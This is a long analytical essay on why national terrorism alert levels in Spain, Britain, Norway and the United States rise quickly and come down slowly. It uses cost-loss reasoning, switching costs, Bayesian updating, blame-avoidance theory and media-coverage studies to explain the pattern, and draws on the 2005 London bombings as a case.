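Spain's interior minister, Jorge Fernández Díaz, raised the level from 3 to 4 on 26 June 2015 after attacks in France, Tunisia and Kuwait. NDTV's *Spain Raises Terror Alert Level to High After Attacks* (2015) quotes him as saying that he had made the decision himself and that Spain was close to some of the places attacked. Proximity was a much less useful reason than Sweden's for deciding when to lower the level, because Spain will always be close to France.

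Spain's alert has stayed at level 4 through terrorist attacks at home and abroad. Three days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, the Spanish Ministry of Home Affairs' *Press statement from Ministry of Home Affairs on false information* (2015) confirmed that the level had not changed. After the attacks in Catalonia in August 2017, experts advised the government that the conditions for level 5, which is for an imminent attack, were still not met. La Moncloa's *Spain maintains counter-terrorism alert at level 4* (2017) reports that ministers instead sent more police to crowded places and tourist areas and stepped up protection of likely targets.

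Spain has repeatedly tightened security measures within level 4. In October 2023 the acting interior minister chaired a meeting of the board that assesses the terrorist threat and then ordered extra measures within that level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Grande-Marlaska ha presidido la reunión de la Mesa de Valoración*. For Easter 2026 the ministry ordered police chiefs to apply the level 4 measures with special intensity, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Reforzamiento de especial intensidad de las medidas correspondientes al nivel 4* (2026). Spain in effect has several response levels inside one threat level. Police can adjust their work to the danger, but people who see only the number can't tell when the response has changed.

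Among these countries, Spain is the best candidate for a stuck alert level. In slides from June 2026, the Real Instituto Elcano (2026), a Madrid think tank, described jihadist terrorism in Spain as currently low in intensity and unsophisticated, but also as the country's main terrorist threat. In a written answer published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, the government argued that a large number of arrests showed effective prevention and did not automatically mean greater danger. That is a fair point, but it also means the government would need evidence other than arrests to justify keeping the level at 4. It may well have that evidence, but it has not said publicly what would have to change for Spain to return to 3.

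### Why some levels move and others don't

Spain and Australia both reserve the next level up for a specific or imminent attack. Everything short of that, from a background worry to the aftermath of a massacre, can fall within the same level. A level that wide will last a long time even if officials are willing to lower it. A ratchet would still let the level rise after bad news, but neither country's level rose even after very bad news. A long stay at one level is therefore weaker evidence of a ratchet than it first appears, though the width of the level doesn't entirely excuse Spain, which still has level 3 available below.

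Norway can report a change in danger without changing its alert level. B.T.'s *Norge ser øget risiko for forsøg på terror i 2027* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Norwegian police security service, PST, moved the risk of attempted terrorist attacks in the coming year from "possible" to "likely" but left the overall level at "moderate", the third of five. PST had previously raised the level from moderate to high over the escalation in the Middle East, and police officers who normally patrol unarmed had started carrying guns, according to Dawn. Norway has therefore lowered its level at least once. Its "moderate" is compatible with a likely attack, whereas Britain's is not, so levels can't be compared by name.

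Officials gave the clearest explanations for lowering an alert level when they had had a clear reason for raising it. Swedish officials could check whether extremists still singled out Sweden, ASIO could count the people who intended to attack, and American officials could check whether the relevant date had passed.

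## Working out how slowly a level should come down

Sweden kept its level at 4 for months after the reason for raising it had weakened, and outsiders could not tell whether that was too long. Judging such a delay requires some idea of how long a careful agency would have waited. In simple cases, this can be worked out from what protection costs, what it saves and how quickly evidence arrives. Most of the figures below are round numbers made up to illustrate the method.

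### Why "better safe than sorry" does not explain a ratchet

Suppose protective measures cost $C$ a month and prevent a loss of $L$ if an attack comes. An agency that protects pays $C$ whatever happens. An agency that doesn't protect loses $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of an attack that month. Protection is therefore worth having when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Weather forecasters have used this cost-loss rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on ensemble weather forecasting, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. If the measures cost 10 a month and the loss is 1,000, the threshold is 1% a month.

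Real measures rarely prevent the whole loss. When they prevent only part of it, *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold as $C/(L + C - M)$, where $M$ is the total the user pays if the event happens despite the precaution, including the precaution's own cost. If the measures prevent 80% of the loss, $M$ is 210 and the threshold rises to 1.25%. The denominator is the loss averted, so less effective measures need a higher probability of the event to justify them.

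"Better safe than sorry" is an argument about the size of $L$. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.1%, so officials should raise the level much sooner. But they should also lower it once the probability falls below 0.1%, because the formula doesn't depend on the current level. A very large potential loss can therefore justify keeping the level high nearly all the time, but it isn't a reason to use different thresholds for raising and lowering it.

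The same holds for a scale with several levels. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, recommend that forecasters issue the highest warning for which the chance of conditions at least that bad exceeds a fixed threshold. If missing an event is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. They tried this on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. The official forecasts, which meteorologists curate by hand, gave no warning in 178 cases of heavy rain and produced 531 warnings when no heavy rain came. An automated system gave no warning in 296 cases and produced 205 false alarms. The overall penalties were almost the same. The meteorologists' forecasts leaned towards caution, which is different from being slow to withdraw a warning.

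Caution can become a ratchet if the threshold for a warning falls over time. Some popular forecast scores reward a warning whenever the risk is above the event's average rate in the sample. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster trying to maximise such a score may start by warning at a 5% risk and end up warning at 2%. If security officials likewise judged "high" against recent experience, a falling danger would lower the threshold too, and the alert level could stay up indefinitely.

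### The cost of changing the level

Changing a level costs something in itself. Organisations have to pass on the news, redeploy guards and rewrite rosters. Suppose each change costs 60, the measures still cost 10 a month, the loss is still 1,000 and officials expect conditions to last 12 months. Raising the level is worth it if twelve months of net benefit exceed the cost of the change:

$$12 \times (1000p - 10) > 60, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 1.5\%$$

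Lowering it is worth it if twelve months of net savings exceed the same cost:

$$12 \times (10 - 1000p) > 60, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 0.5\%$$

Between 0.5% and 1.5%, officials should leave the level wherever it is. This is hysteresis, and here it comes from costs alone.

Economists see the same pattern in firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price moves randomly. The price at which the firm should enter is higher than its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entering, and the price at which it should leave is lower than its running cost minus the interest on the cost of leaving. Both prices differ significantly from the running cost even when the costs of entering and leaving are small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, used an analogy with financial options to explain why firms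 put up with operating losses for long periods before closing. A firm that is losing money can still close later, but if it closes now it has to pay to come back.

The calculation for alert levels also understates the gap if officials expect to reverse the change. Lowering the level for a lull and then raising it again costs 120. Even if the danger vanished, the lower level would save only 10 a month, so the lull would have to last more than a year to recover that cost. If the danger fell to 0.2% a month, the lull would have to last more than 15 months. It therefore makes sense that Swedish analysts insist on a "relatively permanent" decrease.

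The cost of changing the level is a reason to delay raising it as well as lowering it. An agency that raises its level overnight on thin evidence and then refuses to lower it because of the disruption is applying the argument in only one direction. That would be consistent if lowering cost more than raising, perhaps because the agency would have to dismiss trained guards whom it could not easily rehire. If raising cost 20 and lowering cost 100, the threshold for raising would be about 1.2% and the threshold for lowering about 0.2%. If lowering cost 120, officials would never do it. Anyone who relies on this argument should be able to explain what makes lowering so expensive.

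Switching costs can even make the best policy slower to raise a level than to lower it. Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2007), in *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations*, modelled an observer who must infer the danger from events that are more frequent when the danger is high. They gave the American terrorism alert as an example of a system with costly announcements. In their worked example, the dangerous state holds a quarter of the time and each dangerous spell is short. When enough time remains, the observer should often keep announcing "normal" even when danger is fairly likely, because the danger will probably pass before the benefit of a higher level exceeds the cost of raising and then lowering it. Switching costs favour whichever state usually lasts longer, so they favour a high level only where dangerous periods are long and lulls are short.

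In Britain, the burden of changing security measures justifies little delay in lowering the threat level from severe to substantial, because the response level is "heightened" at both. That burden is a better reason to keep physical security steady while the threat level changes.

Waiting can also be worthwhile when useful information is due soon. Suppose the danger has fallen to 0.4% a month, so that lowering the level would save a net 6 a month, and an investigation will report in four weeks. If officials lower the level now and raise it again because of the report, they waste 120 on two changes. Waiting is better if the chance that the report will lead them to raise it again is more than 6/120, or 5%. JTAC's delay in early 2005, while investigators followed up the remaining leads, fits this reasoning. Once the report arrives, the same argument justifies further waiting only if another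 piece of information is due.

### Bad news comes suddenly and good news slowly

Even without any costs of switching, a well-informed agency should usually become worried faster than it becomes reassured. Suppose there are 2 attacks a year when the danger is high and 0.5 a year when it is normal. An attack is four times as likely in any given week if the danger is high, so one attack multiplies the odds of high danger by 4. Time without an attack reduces the odds, but only gradually. After $n$ attacks in $t$ years,

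$$\text{odds} = \text{starting odds} \times 4^n \times e^{-1.5t}$$

where 1.5 is the difference between the two rates. The quiet time needed to cancel one attack is

$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{1.5} \approx 0.92 \text{ years}$$

or about 11 months.

If officials initially see a 20% chance that the danger is high, an attack raises it to 50% in a day. Three quiet months bring it down to 41%, six to 32% and 11 back to 20%. An agency that looked only at attacks could therefore reasonably take nearly a year to lower its alert level after one.

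Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, found the same pattern in a model of companies trying out new equipment with an unknown failure rate. The companies become more pessimistic as soon as a failure occurs and gradually more optimistic while there are none.

This does not push beliefs upwards on average. For someone who has the rates right, the small chance of a large increase in any month exactly balances the large chance of a small decrease. The evidence justifies sharp rises and slow declines, but not a level that stays up after the decline is complete.

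Eleven months without an attack don't prove safety, because there is a 16% chance of getting through them even if the danger is still high. If the danger is normal, there is a 37% chance that an attack interrupts the wait.

### Protection can hide the evidence for removing it

The calculations so far assume that officials see every attempted attack. Now suppose that protection stops 80% of attacks and nobody counts the ones it stops. Officials will see only 0.4 attacks a year when the danger is high and 0.1 when it is normal. An attack that gets through still multiplies the odds of high danger by 4, but a quiet period is now much weaker evidence that the danger is normal, because protection would make quiet periods common even if the danger were high. The quiet time needed to cancel one attack is now $\ln 4 / 0.3$, or about 4.6 years.

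| Share of attacks stopped and not counted | Quiet time needed to cancel one attack |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 50% | 1.8 years |
| 80% | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 9.2 years |
| All | No amount is enough |

The more effective the protection is, the longer its users have to wait to find out whether they still need it. If they treat 11 quiet months with protection as if they had been unprotected, they will lower the level too early. When 80% of attacks are hidden, those 11 months reduce the odds that protection is still needed by only a quarter.

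In Keller and Rady's model, a company that abandons the new equipment stops learning about it, unless other companies keep using it. A very brief trial doesn't help a company that is already far too pessimistic to use it. If nothing fails, the company becomes slightly more optimistic but still prefers not to use the equipment, and if something fails, it becomes even more pessimistic. For the same reason, officials would learn very little from lifting a security measure for a weekend.

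The 80% figure is plausible. RUSI's figures for 2021 and 2022 include eight disrupted plots, and three attacks went ahead in those years. If all eight plots would otherwise have become attacks, MI5 and the police stopped 8 out of 11, or 73%. With so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%, which would put the waiting time anywhere from 1.5 to 15 years if nobody counted the disrupted plots, but somebody does count them. Investigators also stop many of the plots, and they carry on whatever the threat level is, so the extra measures at a high level hide less than these figures suggest.

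Counting blocked attempts brings the waiting time back to 11 months. The wait is shorter still if officials track a sign that occurs ten times as often as attacks, 20 times a year when the danger is high and 5 times when it is normal. About five weeks ($\ln 4 / 15$ years) without that sign is then enough to offset the evidence from one attack.

A frequent sign is useful only if it also becomes rarer when the danger falls. Counter Terrorism Policing says it receives around 22,000 contacts a year from the public through its hotline and website, and passes one in five to its officers. Those contacts are frequent enough, but people may report more simply because the level is high. Terrorism arrests are also frequent, but their number has hardly changed with the level.

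Disrupted plots look more useful. Britain averaged 9.0 a year up to November 2019 and 3.3 a year from 2020. If those rates are typical of high and normal danger, each new disrupted plot multiplies the odds of high danger by 2.7, and about nine weeks without another cancels that increase. This is only a rough illustration, because both rates come from the same periods they are supposed to explain. The public also couldn't do the calculation as events unfold, because MI5 gives running totals only occasionally.

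Protection creates a harder problem if it deters attackers from trying. Officials can count the attempts they block but not those that were never made, so a low count would make the danger look smaller than it would be without protection. They would need evidence of what comes before an attempt, such as whether extremists still want to attack the country.

### When the danger can change by itself

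These waiting times depend on the assumptions that the danger is either high or normal throughout, that officials know the attack rate in each case, and that attacks arrive independently. Copycat attacks would violate the last assumption and make a second attack less informative than the first. The first assumption is also unrealistic, because terrorist groups collapse and new ones form whether or not anyone has lowered a level.

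The equations in Bayraktar and Ludkovski allow for this. Let $q$ be the probability that the danger is high, $a$ the yearly rate at which normal danger becomes high, $b$ the yearly rate at which high danger becomes normal, and $d$ the difference between the yearly rates of visible events in the two states. Between events,

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = a(1-q) - bq - d\,q(1-q)$$

The last term is how much the absence of events lowers $q$. The first two describe changes in the danger that would happen whether or not anyone was watching. Suppose high danger lasts two years on average and normal danger lasts eight, so danger is high 20% of the time. The table shows how long $q$ takes to fall from 50% to 20% if there are no further events, and how low it can eventually go.

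| What officials can see | Time if the danger is fixed | Time if the danger can change | Lowest $q$ that quiet alone can reach if the danger can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempted attack | 11 months | 9 months | 6% |
| Only the 20% that get through | 4.6 years | 2.3 years | 14% |
| A sign ten times as frequent | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 1% |

There is less reason to wait very long when the danger can end by itself. This possibility halves the waiting time when 80% of attacks are hidden. Even if protection hid every attack, $q$ would fall from 50% to 25% in about 2.9 years, just because dangerous periods tend to end. So an agency with no evidence can still have reason to worry less, provided it has some idea how long such periods usually last.

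As the last column shows, $q$ never falls to zero, however many quiet months pass, because a new danger could begin at any time. The weaker the evidence, the higher $q$ stays. Suppose the measures cost 45 a month and prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000. By the cost-loss rule, they are worth keeping while $q$ is above about 12%. Officials who see every attempt would get below that threshold after about 15 quiet months, but for officials who see only the attacks that get through, $q$ would stop falling at 14%. They could follow the rule correctly every month and keep the measures for ever, even if the danger had returned to normal years earlier. They would need better evidence to get $q$ below the threshold.

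### What counts as justified caution

A permanently high level is justified if the loss from an attack is so large that protection is worth its cost even in normal times. In the example where measures cost 10 a month and the loss is 1,000, a rate of 0.5 attacks a year would justify them, since the chance of an attack would be about 4% a month and the threshold is 1%. Officials who believe the loss is that large should defend the measures as permanent instead of presenting them as a response to a temporary emergency.

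A delay is justified if its length roughly matches the evidence officials have. After an attack, a year is reasonable for an agency that can observe only attacks. It is hard to defend for an agency that used to see an informative sign every few weeks and no longer does. Several years can be reasonable where protection hides most attempts, but an agency that argues this should also try to count those attempts. JTAC lowered the British level in February 2022, 86 days after raising it in response to the Liverpool bombing. At the rates used here, 86 days without an attack would have reduced the odds by only 30%, so JTAC either had better evidence than attack counts or thought the bombing was a weaker sign of danger than these rates imply.

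Switching costs justify a gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering a level, as long as officials also accept a delay in raising it. Fear of blame for lowering too early may explain a longer delay, but these calculations should leave it out because it isn't part of the harm from the danger or the burden of the measures.

A critic can test an agency's caution by asking what evidence it is waiting for, how often it would expect to see that evidence if the danger were still high, and whether the alert measures themselves could be hiding it. The agency may be unable to answer in public because the intelligence is classified, but it should be able to answer whoever reviews its decisions, because without those answers it can't know when it has waited long enough.

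## Allowing for blame, publicity and institutional interest

An official who lowers an alert level takes a personal risk that the cost-loss rule leaves out. Few people notice if nothing happens afterwards, but if an attack follows, everyone can see who lowered the level and when. British analysts were in this position in 2005, when an attack followed their decision to lower the level. The inquiry into the attack produced an unusually full account of how they had reached that decision.

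### The reduction of May 2005

JTAC lowered the national level from "severe general" to "substantial" on 26 May 2005, once investigators had discounted their remaining leads. The head of MI5 later told the Intelligence and Security Committee that the level was also lowered because officials believed, wrongly, that breaking up plots in 2004 had weakened the terrorists' capability. On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network.

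JTAC had wrongly judged that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack Britain. Two of the bombers had been in Pakistan from November 2004 to February 2005, and the agencies think they probably received some training there, so preparations may well have begun before the level came down. MI5's caseload had also grown to around 800 primary investigative targets by July 2005, from just over 500 a year earlier.

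The committee still judged the reduction by the intelligence available in May, which is the right standard, and found it "not unreasonable". Judging by the outcome would count every reduction before an attack as a mistake and every unnecessary month at a high level as a success.

The committee also thought the reduction was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the bombings. The separate level for land transport, which covered the London Underground, was already "substantial" and stayed there. The committee relied on transport officials and the police to judge the reduction's practical effect, and they had an interest in denying that anyone had relaxed. But MI5 had come across two of the bombers in 2004, on the edge of another investigation, and its decision to put investigators' time into more urgent cases probably mattered more than the threat level.

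The intelligence services faced blame ten months before the committee's report came out. On 19 July, Dawn reported growing pressure on them after the New York Times obtained JTAC's assessment. Coverage concentrated on the sentence saying that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack, and gave much less attention to the same summary's warning that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". Ministers were also blamed, even though JTAC had made the decision. The abstract of Phythian's *Intelligence, Policy-Making and the 7 July 2005 London Bombings* (2005) attributes the reduction to the Labour Party.

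The committee recommended more openness with the public, a standard way of showing how incomplete the intelligence might be, and a clearer system that would help users decide how to respond. The government responded in writing and, in 2006, by introducing a public five-level scale. According to the Birmingham Post, the new scale merged two grades of "severe" and dropped the lowest level, "negligible".

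The recommendation about missing intelligence had less visible results. *Cautious confidence*, RUSI's commentary on the next reduction to substantial in July 2009, reported that new systems were making the quality of intelligence clearer as it passed between departments. But the published level is still a single word, so the public cannot tell from "substantial" whether analysts can see most of what extremists are doing or very little of it.

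### Did JTAC lower the level again on 21 July?

Four more bombers tried and failed to attack London's transport network on 21 July 2005. According to The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered*, JTAC had cut the level from critical to severe general hours before the attempted attacks and reversed the decision immediately after them. If so, the reduction had already taken effect and was not merely planned.

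Other reports from that August don't fit this account. *Terror threat secretly lowered*, from Politics.co.uk, repeated the Sunday Telegraph's claim that a reduction on 18 August was the first since the July bombings, and VOA News' *British Media* attributed the claim to the Sunday Times as well. The newspapers may have ignored a reduction that lasted only hours. Sources also disagree about the level after 7 July. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The London Bomb Incidents of 7 and 21 July 2005* gives it as "severe specific", which was not a level on the scale.

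The story is plausible but unconfirmed. The Intelligence and Security Committee's account can't settle it, because the Committee left out the events of 21 July to avoid prejudicing criminal proceedings.

### How often would chance produce this?

Two later attacks also came soon after reductions. On 3 June 2017, a week after JTAC lowered the level from critical to severe, attackers killed eight people at London Bridge and Borough Market. On 29 November 2019, 25 days after JTAC lowered it from severe to substantial, a man killed two people near London Bridge. Not counting the disputed reduction of 21 July, there were eleven known reductions from May 2005 onwards: one that May, one that August and the nine since publication began. Fatal attacks followed three of them within six weeks.

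Suppose attacks arrive at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of at least one in the 42 days after a reduction is

$$p = 1 - e^{-42\lambda/365}$$

and the chance that attacks follow at least three of eleven reductions is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

| Attacks per year | Chance of an attack within six weeks of one reduction | Chance that this happens at least once in eleven reductions | Chance that it happens at least three times |
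|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 47% | 2% |
| 1 | 11% | 72% | 11% |
| 2 | 21% | 92% | 40% |
| 3 | 29% | 98% | 67% |

At about 2.25 attacks a year, Britain's rate between July 2021 and mid-November 2022, three or more such coincidences would occur by chance 48% of the time. But all three attacks killed people, and fatal attacks are rarer than attacks in general, so the rows for 0.5 and 1 attacks a year may be a fairer comparison, and at those rates the sequence looks unusual. If the disputed reduction and the failed bombings of 21 July also count, the chance of four coincidences in twelve is about 3% at one attack a year and 22% at two.

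These figures probably make the sequence look stranger than it was. The six-week window was chosen only because it is just long enough to include the 2005 bombings. Attacks also cluster. Britain had five between March and September 2017, and JTAC lowered the level in May, in the middle of that wave. At that rate, any given six weeks would have about a two-in-three chance of including an attack.

The reductions in May 2005 and November 2019 did not change the general response level, but the one in May 2017 ended the "exceptional" response that goes with the critical level. Lower protection could therefore plausibly have helped the attackers only in 2017, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

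The most important column for an official shows the chance of at least one coincidence. At one attack a year, an agency that lowers its level eleven times has a 72% chance of seeing an attack within six weeks of at least one of those decisions, even if every decision is right. Attacks also happen within six weeks of reviews that leave the level unchanged, but nobody counts those as coincidences.

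### How blame can hold a level up

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians are often keener to avoid blame than to claim credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. The paper is a theoretical essay that draws on political examples and does not test the claim statistically. The strategies it describes include passing a decision to someone else and adopting an automatic rule that removes one's own discretion. Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) grouped such strategies into managing how a decision looks, making someone else responsible, and choosing policies or procedures that are hard to criticise.

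The cost-loss rule shows when fear of blame becomes a ratchet. Take the earlier example, with a cost $C$ of 10 a month, a loss $L$ of 1,000 and a threshold of 1%, and suppose officials also expect blame worth $B$ if an attack comes while the level is low. They will want protection when

$$p > \frac{C}{L + B}$$

If $B$ is 1,000, the threshold is 0.5%. As long as $B$ is the same whether officials lowered the level or never raised it, they will raise it too early and lower it too late, but they will use the same threshold in both directions, so the level won't get stuck high.

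If people blame officials more for lowering an alert level than for failing to raise it, officials will keep the level high at a risk too small to make them raise it. Suppose the blame is worth 1,000 for lowering the level and 250 for failing to raise it. Officials will then raise the level when the risk reaches 0.8% but lower it only when the risk falls below 0.5%. At 0.6%, they would keep the current level, whether high or low, even though nothing about the danger or the costs justifies treating the two cases differently.

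Britain's record offers some support for this theory. After the bombings, the level did not return to substantial until July 2009. "It is a brave person who decides to reduce the threat level," RUSI wrote at the time. It urged analysts to keep their nerve and resist politicians who might fear tempting fate. The Home Office announced the change to journalists in a brief email that gave no specific reason, according to Travel Agent Central's *British Government Lowers Terror Alert Level*, which cited the Associated Press. The home secretary stressed that the threat remained "real and serious", and RUSI thought ministers seemed reluctant to say that it had fallen. Hood would call this managing how a decision looks. But the plots of 2006 and 2007 could explain the four-year wait just as well.

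What happened after the 2019 attack is harder to reconcile with the theory. JTAC did not restore the higher level, and it reversed each of its next two increases within about three months. Perhaps analysts had grown used to the risk. They may also have had less reason to fear blame, because much of the public argument in 2019 was about why the attacker, a convicted terrorist, was out of prison.

### Rises make the news and falls don't

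Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, examined the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC from October 2001 to December 2004. They found 373 summaries of reports on terrorist threats in a television archive. Their coders recorded where each item appeared in the programme, how long it lasted and whose warning it reported.

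All 23 reports of a higher national or local alert led the programme, compared with 13% of reports of a lower one. Reports of a national increase lasted 5 minutes 20 seconds on average, and reports of a national reduction lasted 1 minute 34 seconds. For local alerts, the averages were 2 minutes 56 seconds for increases and 20 seconds for reductions. When the colour rose to orange in May 2003, CBS devoted 642 words to the change. Ten days later, CBS reported the reduction in 43 words and NBC didn't mention it.

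Some of this difference is reasonable, because people may need to do something when the level rises and can usually carry on as normal when it falls. But it means officials get little credit for a reduction. It can also leave the public thinking the level is higher than it is. An attack after an unnoticed reduction would then look like a failure that officials had hidden.

On the other hand, officials can easily lower a level when nobody hears about it, because nobody objects. American officials ended each of the five nationwide orange alerts within 30 days despite this coverage, so unequal publicity alone can't keep a level up.

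Nacos and colleagues also compared official warnings with opinion polls. The monthly number of official warnings correlated at 0.83 with the share of people who called terrorism the country's most important problem, and at 0.73 with the share who thought an attack very likely within a few months. However, warnings and worry both declined after the autumn of 2001, and two declining series will correlate even if neither affects the other.

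Public fear might also sustain security measures without encouragement from officials. The Cato Institute argues that fear of terrorism has shown little sign of waning since 2001 and that it is hard to convince people such a threat is over. The polls in Nacos and colleagues' paper only partly support this. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about another major attack fell from 41% in October 2001 to 24% in August 2005. But in July 2005, 75% still expected a catastrophic attack in the near future, up from 71% a few weeks after September 11.

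### Do leaders gain from a high level?

The sociologist Robb Willer tested whether terrorism warnings raised President Bush's approval ratings. His data covered 26 federal warnings and 131 Gallup polls between February 2001 and May 2004, according to *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush's approval ratings* (2004), a Cornell release reposted on the site A Technology Job Is No Excuse. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reports that he took the warnings from the Washington Post and used regressions to look for changes in approval after each one. Approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning, according to the New York Sun's *Study*. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, which suggests that people were rallying behind the president rather than judging his security policy.

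By contrast, Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, found that orange alerts made people more concerned about terrorism but had no effect on approval. Their measure was narrower than Willer's, which included any federal warning of increased terrorist activity, so both findings could be correct.

Willer later took part in an experiment on the 2008 presidential election with a national sample of 1,282 adults, described in START's *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Government Terror Warnings*. The researchers had expected terrorist threats to increase support for conservatives. Willer suggested afterwards that discontent with Bush's approach to terrorism might have affected how people saw the Republican candidate, John McCain. Some leaders may therefore not get the boost that Bush got in the years after September 11.

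British evidence also gives little support to the idea of an electoral motive. Earlier research had found that support for Theresa May fell after the Manchester bombing in 2017, but Horiuchi and Johnson reanalysed the data, allowing for a steady trend over time, and found no significant effect. The threat level rose to critical after the bombing, so neither the attack nor the higher alert seems to have noticeably increased her support.

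Even if Willer is right, a boost after a warning gives a president a reason to issue warnings, not to keep the level high. A president who wanted another 2.75 points would have to lower the level before raising it again. That motive would produce frequent changes rather than the long spells at a high level that a ratchet produces.

A frightening threat helps agencies argue for staff and money, but MI5's growth did not depend on keeping the national level at severe. When the level came down in July 2009, RUSI reported that MI5 had 3,500 staff and expected to have 4,100 by 2011. According to RUSI's *Situation Critical?*, JTAC uses the highest level sparingly, partly because agencies bear much of its burden. Agencies may therefore have an interest in bringing the level down from the top but little reason to lower it further.

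### Higgs against Posner and Vermeule

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs argued that government shrank after each war or depression, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Some agencies and legal precedents survived, and people who had grown used to a larger government became more willing to accept one.

Posner and Vermeule objected that ratchet theories lack a mechanism. Inertia can't be the mechanism, because it should also make emergency powers hard to introduce. Posner and Vermeule also pointed out that many emergency powers disappear when the emergency ends.

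This argument is strong against the idea that power only ever grows, but weaker against Higgs, who allowed for partial reversals and did offer a mechanism, ideological change. Ideology can shift in one direction for a long time, because each expansion of government makes the next seem more normal. These shifts are hard to measure separately from other causes of government growth. If population and technology are the real explanation, as Posner and Vermeule suggest, government should have grown fairly steadily, whereas if Higgs is right, it should have jumped in each crisis and stayed above its earlier trend.

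For alert levels, unequal blame is the kind of force that Posner and Vermeule asked for. It can explain why a level comes down late, but not why it would never come down, since the evidence of safety may eventually outweigh the fear. Britain's nine published reductions are the sort of reversals Posner and Vermeule had in mind.

Higgs's ratchet account fits protective measures better than it fits the published alert level. When American officials lowered the alerts for banks and public transport, for example, they kept some of the added security.

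### Taking the pressure off

The most obvious remedy is to make the decision independent of ministers, as Britain had already done by 2005. JTAC could lower the level without asking a politician to take responsibility, but its analysts could still be blamed, and so could the government. By Weaver's reasoning, ministers who delegate the decision may partly be protecting themselves, in which case the analysts fear the blame instead.

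Other countries' records don't show that independence makes much difference to how long levels stay high. Spain's interior minister said he had raised the level himself in 2015, and it has not come down. American politicians also controlled their colour scale, and Bush personally approved the rise of May 2003, but the nationwide alerts ended within weeks. Britain's independent analysts kept the level at severe or above for more than five years from 2014. These countries faced different dangers, so the comparison is rough. The better argument for independence is that it removes any temptation to use the level for political gain.

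Publishing the reasons for a reduction when it is made looks more promising. The committee could defend JTAC in 2006 because a written assessment from May 2005 recorded what analysts knew, doubted and had warned about. If the government had published a summary when it lowered the level, newspapers could still have quoted the most embarrassing sentence after the bombings, but they could not have presented it as a secret.

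Officials may also have faced less opposition than they feared. On the day of the reduction, *Level of terrorism threat 'to be downgraded'* (Woodcock, 2005) reported that Patrick Mercer, the Conservative spokesman on homeland security, was criticising the government for keeping quiet about it and wanted a minister to tell people that "things are a bit better". When the level fell again in August, Mercer accepted JTAC's right to lower it but again objected to the secrecy.

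Published reasons need to mention gaps in the intelligence, but a general warning about unknown plots is always true and could justify keeping any level high for ever. The committee acknowledged that a system based only on the worst case would arguably be of little use to people making security decisions. Charles Clarke, the home secretary in 2005, told the committee that it was very difficult to base action on intelligence "we do not have". Instead of giving a general warning, analysts could say how much of the known extremist activity they can investigate and whether that share has changed.

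Officials could also say in advance how often an attack is likely to follow a reduction. Mike Burgess came close to this in Australia when he lowered the level and predicted that it would have to go up again. British officials could go further and give a number. If they expect about one attack a year, they could say that about one reduction in nine will be followed by an attack within six weeks by chance alone. An inquiry could then compare that figure with the record, though giving it wouldn't spare officials criticism after a massacre.

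## Counting the costs of a permanently high level

Officials can avoid blame by leaving an alert level high, but other people bear the consequences. Some of these are financial, such as police overtime. A high level also makes people less attentive to the next warning, which is harder to measure.

The term "alert fatigue", often used for this loss of attention, covers several problems. People may stop believing warnings because the threats in earlier ones did not materialize. They may believe a warning but stop noticing it because it never changes. Or the level may already be too high for officials to raise it when the danger grows. Each problem needs its own evidence, because keeping the level at severe for five years differs from issuing a string of false alarms.

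### How much a constant alert tells people

Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, a study of the American colour codes, used Bayes's rule to work out how far an alert should change someone's mind. If $A$ means that an attack is coming and $B$ means that an alert is in force,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Suppose an attack is coming in 1% of weeks, and officials have an alert in force in 80% of those weeks. The alert's value then depends on how often it is also in force when no attack is coming.

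| Share of quiet weeks under alert | Chance that an attack is coming, given an alert |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the alert is as common in quiet weeks as in dangerous ones, so people learn nothing from it, even if they aren't tired of alerts and trust officials completely.

The chance of an attack on any one site is smaller still. If the attack is equally likely to hit any of 100 targets, even the 13.9% in the top row becomes 0.14% for each. Shapiro and Cohen therefore argue that narrower alerts give people more reason to act.

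They also point out that success can damage an alert system. If extra security deters attackers, the public sees an alert but no attack, which looks just like a false alarm.

### Disbelief after false alarms

The best evidence on false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across areas from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The study did not measure what people did when they heard a warning.

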